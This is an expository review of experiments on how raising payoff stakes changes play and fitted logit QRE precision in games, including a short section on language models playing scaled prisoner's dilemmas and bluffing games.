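*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999) first reported the experiment that supplied Games A and C, and a journal version followed in 2000. The experiment also used two variants of Game A. Game B multiplies only Column's payoffs by four, and Game D only lowers Row's top prize from 9 to 4. A unit was worth ten cents, so Row's best outcome paid 90 cents in Game A and \$3.60 in Game C. The researchers ran eight sessions with 12 Caltech students in each, and the students played each game for 50 rounds.

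Nash equilibrium predicts the same play in Games A, B and C, with U at 50% and L at 10%. Logit QRE with a constant $\lambda$ predicts different play in each. Game B raises Column's stakes, which makes Column more careful, so L is rarer than in Game A and U is less attractive to Row. Game C raises Row's stakes as well, which makes Row respond more sharply to the advantage U still has, so U is more common than in Game B and L is rarer still. The predicted order for L, from most to least common, is A, B, C. For U it is A, C, B, as long as $\lambda$ is above about 0.56 per unit.

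The table compares the observed frequencies with predictions calculated by holding $\lambda$ at 5.38 per unit, the researchers' estimate for Game A.

| Game | Change from Game A | U predicted | U observed | L predicted | L observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 69.0% | 64.3% | 11.5% | 24.1% |
| B | Column's payoffs times 4 | 55.0% | 63.0% | 10.4% | 24.4% |
| C | All payoffs times 4 | 55.1% | 59.4% | 10.1% | 25.7% |
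| D | Row's 9 becomes 4 | 61.9% | 55.0% | 21.8% | 32.8% |

McKelvey and colleagues tested four predicted stake effects, and none was statistically significant. The three observed frequencies for L are in the reverse of the predicted order, though they are less than two percentage points apart. In their abstract, they report "little support for the payoff magnitude predictions" of the model.

Some of these predictions were very hard to test. At a precision of 5.38, the model predicts that L will differ by less than 1.5 points across Games A, B and C, and that Games B and C will look almost identical, so failing to find such differences means little. The informative prediction is that U will fall by about 14 points when Column's stakes rise, whether or not Row's rise too. U actually fell by 1 point in Game B and 5 in Game C.

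The model did much better with Game D, which changes the payoffs relative to one another. It predicts that U will be 7 points less common in Game D than in Game A and L 10 points more common. The observed differences were 9 points each. So these students reacted to relative payoffs roughly as logit QRE predicts, but quadrupling the amounts had much less effect than the model predicts.

### Reading the fitted precisions

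The estimate of $\lambda$ was 5.38 per unit in Game A and 1.97 in Game C. The Game C estimate is much closer to $5.38/4=1.345$, the value expected if players had ignored the stakes, than to 5.38, the value expected if $\lambda$ were constant.

In Game A's units, effective precision rose from 5.38 to $4\times1.97=7.88$, a factor of about 1.5. It would have quadrupled if $\lambda$ had stayed constant. The implied error in comparing two actions grew from about 3.4 cents to 9.2 cents, a factor of 2.7. Prizes grew by a factor of 4, so the errors shrank a little relative to the prizes. These comparisons are calculated from the published estimates.

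They also rely on a model that fits badly. It predicts L about 11% of the time in Game A, but the students chose it 24% of the time. Giving each player a separate precision shows what goes wrong. The model then fits the observed frequencies perfectly, and we can solve for the precisions directly from the two equilibrium conditions in Game A.

| Game | Row's precision per unit | Column's precision per unit | Row's effective precision | Column's effective precision |
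|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 4.0 | 0.42 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.37 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 4.3 |
| C | 0.06 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 5.6 |

Effective precision is in Game A's units. Column looks almost ten times as precise as Row in Game A, and the common estimate of 5.38 is higher than either player's own value. This can happen because a common precision of 1 would predict that Row plays U 89% of the time, and a precision of 4 would still predict 74%. A higher precision brings the prediction closer to the observed 64%, but makes the predicted frequency of L too low.

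Game B shows the effect of a change in stakes most clearly, because only Column's payoffs changed. Column's precision per unit fell by a factor of 3.7, close to the 4 we would expect if Column ignored the increase, and Row's hardly changed. In Game C, Column's effective precision rose by about 40% and Row's fell by about 40%, so the 1.5-fold rise in the common estimate doesn't mean that both players became a bit more careful. These player-specific values are sensitive to small changes in the frequencies. Column's are especially sensitive because Column's payoff advantage from playing R was only 0.29 units in Game A.

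A constant $\lambda$ predicts a stake effect, so the lack of a significant one counts against it. A single $\lambda$ fitted to Games A and C is about 5. Even with only 300 rounds from each game, which is what one session of six pairs produces, twice the difference in log-likelihood between this fit and separate estimates is about 5.8, above the 5% critical value of 3.84. This calculation treats all rounds as independent, which exaggerates the evidence because the same students made 50 choices each.

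### Letting precision vary between players

Haile and colleagues mention this experiment as one in which logit QRE fails when it has to explain both players with a single parameter. McKelvey and colleagues responded by extending the model. In the extended version, players differ in precision, and $f(\lambda)$ describes how precision is distributed among them. The frequency of U in Game A is then an average over the population,

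$$p=\int\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(10q-1)}}\,f(\lambda)\,d\lambda,$$

and the frequency of L is the corresponding average of Column's choice probabilities. An equilibrium is a pair of averages consistent with each other.

Averaging the logit choices of players with different precisions generally doesn't give the logit choice at their average precision, so the model can produce patterns that no single $\lambda$ can. Suppose 30% of Column players choose at random and the other 70% play L 13% of the time. The overall frequency of L is then $0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.13\approx24\%$, the frequency observed in Game A, even though most Column players choose quite carefully. The extended model fitted the data significantly better than the original.

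The estimated central precision was 4.48 per unit in Game A and 1.12 in Game C. This is exactly a fourfold fall, so by this measure effective precision did not rise at all, and the students played as if the prizes had not increased. But the estimated spread of precision also differs between the two games. If play ignored the stakes entirely, every individual's $\lambda$ would fall to a quarter and the whole distribution would shrink in proportion. A fourfold fall at the centre is necessary for that but not sufficient, because players could still have become more or less alike in their precision.

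For the same choices, effective precision rises by half in one version of the model, while its centre is unchanged in the other. Both results contradict a constant $\lambda$.

### Larger games in Delhi and Leicester

Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, doubled the stakes in two larger games, one with four actions per player and one with six. Each round had one winner, who received 5 rupees in one treatment and 10 in the other. A different group of 20 master's students at the Delhi School of Economics played each combination of game and stakes, in fixed pairs, for 40 rounds. Earnings averaged about 150 rupees, a noticeable sum when a month's room and board in a student dormitory cost about 600.

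Win-or-lose payoffs help here because, with only two amounts of money, curved utility cannot change the relative payoffs. A higher prize can change only the utility gap between the two amounts. Both games also include a dominated action, one that never does better than some other action and sometimes does worse. In the four-action game, against an opponent playing the equilibrium mixture, Row wins a quarter of the time with the dominated action and three eighths of the time with any other. The difference is worth 0.625 rupees at the low stakes and 1.25 at the high stakes. Under logit with a constant $\lambda$ and linear utility, doubling the stakes squares the odds between any two actions. If Row chose the dominated action half as often as another at 5 rupees, Row should choose it a quarter as often at 10.

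Mookherjee and Sopher found large deviations from equilibrium in every treatment. The deviations differed between the two games but did not change materially with the stakes. They also estimated logit models in which players respond to the average payoff that each action has earned them so far. In these models, the coefficient on an action's own past payoff plays a role like that of $\lambda$. The coefficients fluctuated considerably between games, and between early and late rounds of the same game, and showed no clear relation to the size of the prize. These results support neither theories in which people think harder when more money is at stake nor the assumption that precision is stable. With ten pairs per treatment, a modest effect of the stakes could easily have gone undetected.

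Two decades later, Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018), in *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, multiplied the stakes by five. Their 94 subjects at the University of Leicester each made one choice in each of twelve games, eight with three actions and four with four actions, without learning the outcome of any game. Payoffs ranged from £0 to £5 for half the subjects and from £0 to £25 for the rest. Subjects were paid for one randomly selected game, with an average payout of £3.44 in the first group and £17.45 in the second.

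The distribution of choices did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the twelve games. Subjects also rated ten possible reasons for their choices, and the groups differed significantly on only one. Subjects with the lower stakes agreed more strongly that they had aimed for the highest number in the grid.

Suppose that subjects at low stakes choose a game's three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If their $\lambda$ and their beliefs about the opponent stay the same, multiplying the payoffs by five raises the odds between any two actions to the fifth power, so the favourite should then attract 92% of choices. With about 47 people in each group, the tests would almost certainly have detected a shift that large, but they would usually have missed a rise from 50% to 60%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a constant precision per pound, but weak evidence that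 stakes make no difference at all. Pulford and colleagues did not estimate $\lambda$, but if choices really stay the same when payoffs rise fivefold, any fitted precision per pound must fall to a fifth.

### Raising one player's stakes at a time

In all these experiments except Game B, both players' stakes went up together, so a change in play might come from a player's own incentives or from expecting the opponent to behave differently. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, separated these two causes. They recruited 834 people online in January 2020 and another 880 in January 2026, and each made a single paid choice.

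Points in the games were percentage chances of winning a prize. A participant with 40 points had a 40% chance of receiving the prize and otherwise received \$2.00. The prize was \$22.00 in the high-stakes treatment and \$2.50 in the low-stakes treatment. The stake was the difference between the prize and \$2.00, so it rose from 50 cents to \$20, a factor of 40. Everyone saw the same numbers on the screen, so larger numerals alone could not have affected behaviour. Because points were chances of winning, a person who maximizes expected utility would also value them linearly, however curved their utility of money.

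To hold opponents fixed, the researchers matched both high-stakes and low-stakes participants with people from either a group in which everyone had high stakes or one in which everyone had low stakes. Each participant's payoff depended on an opponent's choice, but the participant's own choice did not affect that opponent's payoff. Participants also reported how likely they thought each of their opponent's actions was.

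Both games have four actions and a single equilibrium, which players can find by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. This takes two rounds in the simpler game and three in the harder one. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the equilibrium action and the percentage who chose an action that is dominated from the start.

| Own stakes | Opponent's stakes | Simpler game: equilibrium | Simpler game: dominated | Harder game: equilibrium | Harder game: dominated |
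|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 31.9 | 28.4 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | High | 37.3 | 26.3 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| High | Low | 49.8 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 5.9 |
| High | High | 56.6 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 6.3 |

With controls for age, education and similar characteristics, higher own stakes raised equilibrium play in the simpler game by about 20 percentage points and lowered dominated play by 13. In the harder game, dominated play fell by 5 points, but equilibrium play did not increase. The opponent's stakes had much weaker effects. Participants with higher stakes also took 40 to 45% longer to decide.

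#### What happened to precision

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves fitted a logit rule to the treatments in which both players had the same stakes and found a higher payoff sensitivity when stakes were high. The estimate in the Caltech experiment instead fell from 5.38 to 1.97 because payoffs were measured in a different unit. If payoffs are measured in points, and the points look the same in both treatments, the fitted parameter is an *effective* precision, which already includes the value of the prize.

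We can put the results in the same terms by fitting the logit rule to the published frequencies and calculating expected payoffs from how opponents in the same treatment played. A point is worth half a cent at low stakes and 20 cents at high stakes.

| Game | Stakes | Precision per point | Precision per dollar | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | Low | 0.032 | 6.4 | \$0.28 |
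| Simpler | High | 0.072 | 0.36 | \$5.06 |
| Harder | Low | 0.042 | 8.4 | \$0.22 |
| Harder | High | 0.057 | 0.28 | \$6.39 |

Effective precision rose by a factor of about 2.2 in the simpler game (rough 95% interval 1.5 to 3.4) and 1.4 in the harder one (0.8 to 2.3), so the rise in the harder game could be due to chance. Precision per dollar fell by a factor of 18 in the simpler game and 29 in the harder one. If precision per dollar had stayed at its low-stakes value, nearly everyone playing for high stakes would have chosen the equilibrium action in both games, but only 57% did in the simpler game and 15% in the harder one.

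Diminishing marginal utility of money could explain part of the fall, but not most of it. Even if utility were the logarithm of the payment, the prize would have added nearly 11 times as much utility at high stakes as at low stakes, so effective precision should have risen by the same factor.

#### Mistaken beliefs in the harder game

The harder game also shows how assuming that players have correct beliefs can make their behaviour easy to misinterpret. When both players had high stakes, the equilibrium action earned an average of 43.5 points against actual opponents, and another action earned 34.0. Yet participants chose the equilibrium action 15% of the time and the worse one 30%, which no logit rule with a positive $\lambda$ can explain using those payoffs. Under participants' average *stated* beliefs, however, the equilibrium action was worth about 34 points and the other about 37. Ranking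 all four actions by expected payoff under those beliefs gives the same order as ranking them by how often participants chose them.

A logit rule based on each person's stated beliefs fitted the data with a mean squared error more than 40% lower than that of the rule based on actual play. Payoff sensitivity was still higher at high stakes when the rule used stated beliefs, so the rise does not depend on assuming correct beliefs.

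Raising participants' own stakes generally made their beliefs about opponents more accurate, but they underestimated how much high stakes would improve their opponents' play. In the simpler game with high stakes on both sides, they put the chance of the opponent playing the equilibrium action at 34% on average, but opponents actually played it 57% of the time.

### One precision for several games

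Some researchers have asked whether one precision can describe games that differ in more than scale. In their study of risk aversion in matching pennies, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey fitted all four of the Caltech games with one error rate and a risk-aversion parameter of 0.43. At that value, multiplying a prize by four multiplies its utility by only about 2.2, so a constant precision in utility terms implies a weaker stake effect than a constant precision per dollar. Haile and colleagues note that in the games Goeree, Holt and Palfrey ran themselves, QRE with independent and identically distributed errors failed until they added risk aversion. A single precision may therefore fit several treatments if the utility function can account for some of the variation between them, so such a fit is a joint result about precision and utility.

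Some uses of the model do not require a stable $\lambda$. Haile and colleagues quote Camerer, Ho and Chong's 2004 judgement that QRE "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash". It did so in Games A, B and C, where the students played both U and L more often than in the Nash equilibrium, as logit QRE predicts for *any* positive $\lambda$. The predicted size of those deviations does depend on $\lambda$, and a value taken from Game A would have overstated the effect of quadrupling the stakes.

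### Language models and the size of the numbers

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on large language models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five commercial models each played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against another copy of themselves. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and states the outcomes as penalties to minimize. In the baseline version, each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives no penalty and the other player receives 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by ten factors ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the language of the prompt and gave each player a cooperative or selfish persona, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

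Cooperation rates changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, so an average over the five describes none of them well. The effect of scale also depended strongly on the language. When no stated penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more with the selfish persona than with the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona.

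These are changes in choice frequencies, and the study did not estimate a precision. Its $\lambda$ is the factor that multiplies the penalties, not the logit precision parameter. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which set up a similar test with three older models, uses $\lambda$ in the same way.

A logit rule can be consistent with models moving in opposite directions as payoffs grow. In a repeated game, one model may treat cooperation as the better action because of its effect on later rounds, while another may prefer defection, and larger payoffs should then push the two apart. The reversal between personas is harder to explain this way. Han and colleagues also point out that the interrogation story and the persona do not grow with the penalties. If a model gives the story and persona some fixed weight, multiplying the penalties changes their relative influence,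 so the treatment is no longer purely multiplicative. The Chinese and Arabic prompts described penalties but asked the model to maximize a reward, so a difference between languages may partly be a difference in instructions.

Fitted precision raises a further problem for language models that does not arise with people. A model draws each next word from a probability distribution, which the user can flatten or sharpen with a setting that is also called temperature. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* gives this setting and the payoff unit as reasons not to compare fitted $\lambda$ between games with different payoff scales. To reduce the dependence on units, the paper also reports a measure of effective precision, which is $\lambda$ multiplied by the average gap between the best and worst available payoffs.

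In the paper's bluffing game, a single number for each language model, its general tendency to bluff, predicted new choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium or QRE models tested. That tendency ranged from 11% to 73% across language models. Changing only the description of the game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 65% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. A precision fitted to GPT-4o-mini's choices under one description would have predicted its choices under another poorly, even with identical payoffs.

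### Where the experiments agree and conflict

The table lists changes in choices separately from changes in precision per unit of money. The last two entries for Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves are the calculations above, with both players' stakes raised.

| Experiment | Stakes multiplied by | Change in choices | Change in fitted precision per unit of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and colleagues, Games A and C | 4 | U from 64% to 59%, L from 24% to 26%, not significant | Divided by 2.7 |
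| Mookherjee and Sopher | 2 | No material change | No clear pattern in learning coefficients |
| Pulford and colleagues | 5 | Not significant in any of 12 games | Not estimated |
| Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, simpler game | 40 | Equilibrium action from 32% to 57% | Divided by 18 |
| Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, harder game | 40 | Dominated action from 11% to 6% | Divided by 29 |
| Han and colleagues | Up to 100,000, in numbers only | Substantial, in different directions | Not estimated |

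The human experiments appear to conflict on choice frequencies, because three found no significant effect of the stakes and one found a large effect. Older work is also divided. In centipede games, two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing sum. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves cite experiments with these games in which higher stakes sometimes moved play closer to equilibrium. Pulford and colleagues cite a public goods experiment in which the stakes affected neither cooperation nor punishment.

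Differences in the size of the stake increase explain much of the conflict. In the simpler of the two online games, a 40-fold rise in stakes raised effective precision 2.2 times, as it would if effective precision were proportional to the stakes raised to the power 0.22. Under that rule, a fourfold rise would increase it 1.35 times, not far from the 1.5 estimated for Games A and C. The fivefold rise in Leicester would increase it 1.4 times. In the example with choices of 50%, 30% and 20%, the favourite would then rise to 57%, and a test with 47 people per group would detect that only about one time in ten. Doubling the stakes, as in Delhi, would have an even smaller effect. So we should expect these insignificant results if people respond only weakly to higher stakes.

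There is no reason to treat 0.22 as a constant of human behaviour, since the harder online game gives an exponent of 0.08 with a wide margin of error. The low stakes in that experiment were also extremely small. A choice that lost a participant 10 points reduced the expected payment by 5 cents at low stakes and \$2 at high stakes. Pulford and colleagues cite an earlier review by Camerer and Hogarth in which having some reward at stake mattered more than its size. If that is right, most of the change in the online experiment may have occurred because people started with almost no incentive, and a further rise from \$20 to \$800 might have much less effect.

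The language-model results do not fit any such rule, because no single exponent makes cooperation rise in one model and fall in another. Nobody paid the models, so only the numbers in the prompt changed, whereas the online experiment changed the money and kept the numbers the same. The Caltech and Leicester experiments changed both. None of the four human experiments changed the numbers while holding the money fixed, so they do not show how much people react to the way payoffs are written.

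## Explaining precision estimates that change with the stakes

When the Caltech researchers quadrupled the payoffs, the fitted $\lambda$ fell by more than half. Carelessness among the students is only one possible explanation. People may value each extra dollar less than the one before, choose how much attention to pay, or respond in a way that ignores the scale of the payoffs. They may also differ so much that a single $\lambda$ describes none of them. Each of these can lower the estimate, but they have different implications for other data.

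### Curved utility

Suppose the utility of an amount of money $x$ is $x^{1-r}$, where $r$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value and $r=0$ makes utility proportional to money. Multiplying every prize by $c$ then multiplies every utility by $c^{1-r}$. If precision per unit of utility stays the same, effective precision grows by the same factor. With $r=0.5$, quadrupling the prizes only doubles effective precision.

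Now suppose that precision per unit of utility also falls as stakes rise, in proportion to $c^{-h}$. Effective precision then grows by

$$c^{-h}\times c^{1-r}=c^{1-r-h}.$$

An analyst who treats money as utility divides this by $c$ and finds that precision per dollar has changed by a factor of $c^{-(r+h)}$. In the Caltech experiment it fell by a factor of 2.73 when $c$ was 4, so

$$r+h=\frac{\ln 2.73}{\ln 4}\approx0.72.$$

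The same calculation gives 0.78 and 0.92 for the two online games in which stakes rose 40-fold. These sums are approximate because the underlying fits assumed linear utility.

Scaling the payoffs identifies only the sum $r+h$. A sum of 0.72 could mean strongly curved utility and constant precision ($r=0.72$, $h=0$), or linear utility and precision that falls steeply with the stakes ($r=0$, $h=0.72$). Adding treatments with eight or sixteen times the stakes would not separate these cases, because every pair of $r$ and $h$ with the same sum predicts the same change at every scale.

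### Using unequal prizes to find $r$

Prizes of different sizes within one game can separate $r$ from $h$, because curvature changes their relative utilities and a change in precision does not. In Game A, Row compares a prize of 9 with a prize of 1. In utility terms the larger prize is worth $9^{1-r}$ times the smaller, so Row is indifferent when Column plays L with probability

$$q^*=\frac{1}{1+9^{1-r}}.$$

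The threshold $q^*$ is 10% when $r=0$, 22% when $r=0.43$ and 35% when $r=0.72$. Under any quantal response with correct beliefs, Row plays U more than half the time only if Column plays L more often than $q^*$. The students in Row's role played U 64.3% of the time and those in Column's role played L 24.1% of the time, so $q^*$ must be below 24.1%, which means $r$ must be below about 0.48. If $r+h$ is 0.72, $h$ must be at least about 0.24, and curvature alone would not account for the fall in fitted precision. However, the bound on $r$ is imprecise, because the standard error of the 24.1% is about four percentage points once we allow for each student making many choices.

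In their 2003 study of risk aversion, Goeree and colleagues designed a game to make the effect of curvature much easier to see. It used these payoffs, in cents.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **D** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Row's U and Column's L are safe because they always pay either 160 or 200, while D and R are risky. If utility is proportional to money, Row's expected advantage from U is $320\Pr(R)-170$ and Column's from R is $170-320\Pr(U)$. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays U with probability 53% and Column plays R with the same probability.

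Noise cannot push the probability of R below 50% in this game. If it were below 50%, U would pay less than D, so Row would play U less than half the time. But R would then pay more than L, and Column would play R more than half the time, which is a contradiction. This argument holds for any quantal response rule with symmetric errors. Goeree and colleagues also prove that in the logit version, more risk aversion always lowers the probability of R.

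The experiment had six sessions with 10 to 12 subjects each, at the University of Virginia, Caltech and Pasadena City College. Column chose R 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in every session. Risk-neutral players cannot produce this result at any $\lambda$, so it is evidence about utility curvature that does not depend on estimating precision.

The same subjects also made ten choices between a safe lottery paying 200 or 160 and a risky one paying 370 or 10, with the chance of the higher prize rising from 10% to 100%. A logit model of these choices gave $r=0.31$ (standard error 0.03), not far from the estimate of 0.44 (standard error 0.07) from the game itself. With $r$ and the error rate set to their values from the lottery choices, the model predicts play in the game quite well.

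### What curvature explains in the Caltech data

Goeree and colleagues argue that risk aversion can also explain why quadrupling the stakes changed the Caltech students' play so little. They fitted all four games with $r=0.43$ and one error rate, which amounts to assuming $h=0$. In a replication, Friedman reports that this model predicts U at 65% in Game A, 57% in Game B and 58% in Game C, compared with observed figures of 64%, 63% and 59%. The model fits Games A and C closely but still predicts too large a response to the change in Column's stakes alone.

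Row's prizes quadruple between Games B and C, yet the model predicts almost no change in how often Row plays U. Goeree and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects, sharper responses and greater risk aversion. With power utility, though, multiplying the prizes leaves their relative utilities unchanged, so the only direct effect is to make Row's response 2.2 times as sharp. Row's play barely changes because Column already plays L only slightly more often than the 22% at which Row is indifferent. As Row's response sharpens, Column plays L a little less, which removes most of the remaining advantage. The linear model with $\lambda=5.38$ also predicted no difference between these two games, so the lack of a difference is not evidence for curvature.

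Curvature improves the fit mainly by raising the predicted frequency of L, which is far too low in the linear model. This effect comes from the ratio between the payoffs of 9 and 1, so it would matter even if the stakes had stayed the same.

Also, $r$ may not measure the value of money. Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets, which people who maximize expected utility should value linearly, yet the estimate for his data was $r=0.42$. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the procedure failed to make subjects risk neutral. They also tried a model in which people misjudge probabilities instead. It fitted Ochs's data almost as well, but only if people give small probabilities too little weight, the reverse of the usual finding.

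Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, found something similar when they paid in chances of a prize and asked subjects for their beliefs. Players in one role often avoided the action with the higher expected payoff when it was also more likely to pay nothing. A concave function of the points explains this, but the concavity can't be ordinary risk aversion over money. An $r$ of about 0.4 may therefore partly reflect how people treat large and small *numbers*. If so, we could not use it to predict how behaviour changes when an experimenter raises the value of a point but leaves the numbers on the screen unchanged.

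### Precision that players choose

Attention takes effort, and it is worth more when more money is at stake. *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020) builds this trade-off into the logit model in two stages. Each player first chooses a precision, weighing the effort it requires against its benefit and taking the others' behaviour as given. Play is then a logit QRE in which players may have different precisions. *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games* (Gressani, 2015) had earlier proposed a model with the same kind of trade-off.

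Whether $\lambda$ rises with the stakes in such a model depends on how the cost of attention is specified. Take a single choice in which one action pays $c$ dollars more than the other, and let $P$ be the probability of choosing the better action. The expected gain from attention is $cP$. The cost may be proportional to $\lambda$, which makes it a cost of reducing errors measured in dollars, or to effective precision, $c\lambda$, which makes it a cost of reducing errors relative to the prize. The table illustrates the trade-off by giving the best choice of $\lambda$ in each case, with the cost set so that $\lambda=1$ when the stake is \$1. The calculation is not from either paper.

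| Stake | $\lambda$ per dollar, cost tied to dollar errors | Better action chosen | $\lambda$ per dollar, cost tied to relative errors | Better action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 | 1.00 | 73% | 1.00 | 73% |
| \$4 | 1.09 | 98.8% | 0.73 | 94.8% |
| \$40 | 0.23 | over 99.9% | 0.13 | 99.5% |

In both cases the player makes fewer mistakes at higher stakes. Yet $\lambda$ per dollar eventually falls, because once mistakes are rare there is little left to gain from greater precision. With the cost tied to relative errors, $\lambda$ peaks at about 1.14 when the stake is roughly \$1.35, and by \$4 it is well below its value at \$1. A lower fitted $\lambda$ can therefore accompany *more* attention, and effective precision is the better guide to how hard people are trying.

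The illustration also has a threshold stake of roughly 80 or 90 cents, depending on the type of attention cost. Below it, no amount of attention is worthwhile and the player chooses at random. Just above it, a small increase in the stake has a large effect.

Effective precision grows too fast in these examples to match the online experiment. It rises by a factor of more than five between \$1 and \$40, whereas the estimate for the simpler online game rose by a factor of 2.2. A cost that increases more steeply with precision would slow the growth, so researchers have to estimate or justify the cost function separately. Without some restriction on the cost function, chosen precision can explain many different patterns.

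The best evidence for chosen attention comes from decision times rather than choices. Online participants with higher stakes took 40 to 45% longer to decide, which curved utility alone does not predict. Chosen precision also violates the invariance assumption, since a player's errors depend on that player's own payoffs. But it cannot explain play that stays exactly the same at every scale. Friedman notes that adding a constant to payoffs does not affect his model's response rule, and his theorem implies that such a rule must respond to payoff scale.

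### Precision that grows with experience

In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2023), players acquire precision from experience. They start at $\lambda=0$, choosing uniformly at random. At each level of precision, they respond repeatedly to one another's latest choice probabilities. If play settles down, they can learn more about which actions have higher payoffs, and $\lambda$ rises by a small step. If play starts to cycle, past payoffs are a poor guide to future ones and learning stops. The predicted outcome is the equilibrium at the last level of precision where play was stable.

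Game A shows how this works. Repeated substitution there converged at $\lambda=1$ but not at $\lambda=10$. It converges near an equilibrium when

$$20\lambda^2\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)<1,$$

where the left side is the strength of Row's reaction to Column multiplied by the strength of Column's reaction to Row. At $\lambda=1$ it is 0.41. It reaches 1 at a precision of about 1.66, where the equilibrium has U at 88% and L at 22%.

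In Game C the process stops at exactly the same play, but at a quarter of that precision, about 0.42. Quadrupling everyone's payoffs does not change behaviour, so the final $\lambda$ must fall by a factor of four. Compte cites the Caltech data in support of this prediction, and warns that the final precision is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the units of payoff.

The support is weaker than it looks because, although the predicted 22% for L is close to the observed 24%, the predicted 88% for U is far above the observed 64%. In Game B, where only Column's payoffs quadruple, the process stops at about 0.56, with U at 72% and L at 27%. The model therefore predicts that U falls by 16 percentage points between Games A and B, but the students' frequency fell by one percentage point. These predictions depend on how players adjust, and Compte notes that more gradual adjustment would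 keep play stable up to a higher precision and bring it closer to Nash equilibrium.

Raising the stakes does not make players more attentive in this model. Precision depends on whether players have had enough feedback and whether their opponents' behaviour was stable while they were learning. The model therefore explains little about the experiments in Leicester and online, where nobody had the chance to learn from repeated play.

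### Noise in beliefs

In noisy belief equilibrium, players choose best responses to noisy beliefs, so the scale of payoffs does not affect predicted play. Friedman's version for estimation adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\tau$ to the log odds of the opponent's action, so beliefs are equally likely to be too high or too low.

In Game A, Row prefers U whenever the believed probability of L is above 10%, and Column prefers L whenever the believed probability of U is below 50%. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the equilibrium conditions are

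$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}}{\tau}\right),\qquad q=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\tau}\right).$$

Payoffs affect play only through the cut-offs of 10% and 50%. Multiplying either player's payoffs changes neither cut-off, so Games A, B and C have the same equilibrium at any given $\tau$. Changing the 9 to a 4, as in Game D, moves Row's cut-off to 20%, which changes play.

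Friedman fitted this model and logit QRE to each of the four Caltech games.

| Game | Logit $\lambda$ | Belief noise $\tau$ | U, noisy beliefs | U, observed | L, noisy beliefs | L, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.41 | 1.43 | 75% | 64% | 22% | 24% |
| B | 0.76 | 1.47 | 75% | 63% | 23% | 24% |
| C | 2.01 | 1.75 | 75% | 59% | 27% | 26% |
| D | 7.30 | 1.34 | 66% | 55% | 31% | 33% |

The largest $\lambda$ is almost ten times the smallest, while $\tau$ varies by less than a third. A test cannot reject a single $\tau$ for all four games ($p=0.55$), but strongly rejects a single $\lambda$ ($p<0.001$). The test treats every choice as independent, but Friedman finds that the rejection holds even if the effective sample size is only a tenth of the number of observations. With one parameter for all the games, noisy beliefs fit better than logit QRE, with a log-likelihood of −6,091 compared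 with −6,285. Noisy beliefs also predicted better in 11 of 12 comparisons that used the estimate from one game to predict another.

Although the parameter is stable, the model overpredicts U by 11 to 16 percentage points in every game. Adding risk aversion corrects most of this error. With Friedman's combined estimate of $r=0.39$, the model predicts U at 62% and L at 25% in Games A, B and C. The prediction is still the same in all three games because, with power utility, the factor $c^{1-r}$ cancels when a player compares actions.

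Risk aversion also closes most of the gap between the models. The log-likelihoods become −5,916 for noisy beliefs and −5,926 for logit QRE, and a model that matched every frequency exactly would reach only about −5,912. Noisy beliefs thus fit the Caltech data clearly better than logit QRE with linear utility, but only slightly better than logit QRE with curved utility.

Experiments at a single payoff scale do little to distinguish noisy beliefs from regular QRE. Friedman proves that the two models allow exactly the same set of outcomes in any one game of this kind. Neither model was consistently better in Selten and Chmura's data from 12 matching-pennies games.

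Dominated actions are more informative because a player who best responds to a belief, however mistaken, never chooses a strictly dominated action. Participants in the simpler online game chose one 28% of the time at low stakes and 15% at high stakes. Friedman allows for such choices by adding occasional random mistakes, but their frequency does not depend on payoffs, so it would not fall as stakes rise. He accepts that complete insensitivity to scale may be too extreme for some settings, especially when stakes increase enormously and the game requires several steps of reasoning.

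Friedman and Ward tested the idea more directly by having subjects state beliefs and choose actions several times in each of a series of matching-pennies games, without feedback. They calculated what each subject would have done with no noise in actions, and separately with correct beliefs. Neither calculation matched actual play. Noise in actions mattered more for the player whose own payoffs were unequal, and noise in beliefs mattered more for the opponent. If a model includes only one kind of noise, the parameter for that noise will therefore also reflect some of the other kind.

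### Dividing by the range of payoffs

The economist Nathaniel Wilcox's contextual utility keeps the noise in actions but makes it grow with the prizes. Wilcox proposed it for choices between lotteries. It divides the difference in expected utility by the range between the best and worst outcomes on offer:

$$\ln\frac{P_1}{P_2}=\lambda\,\frac{\bar u_1-\bar u_2}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}.$$

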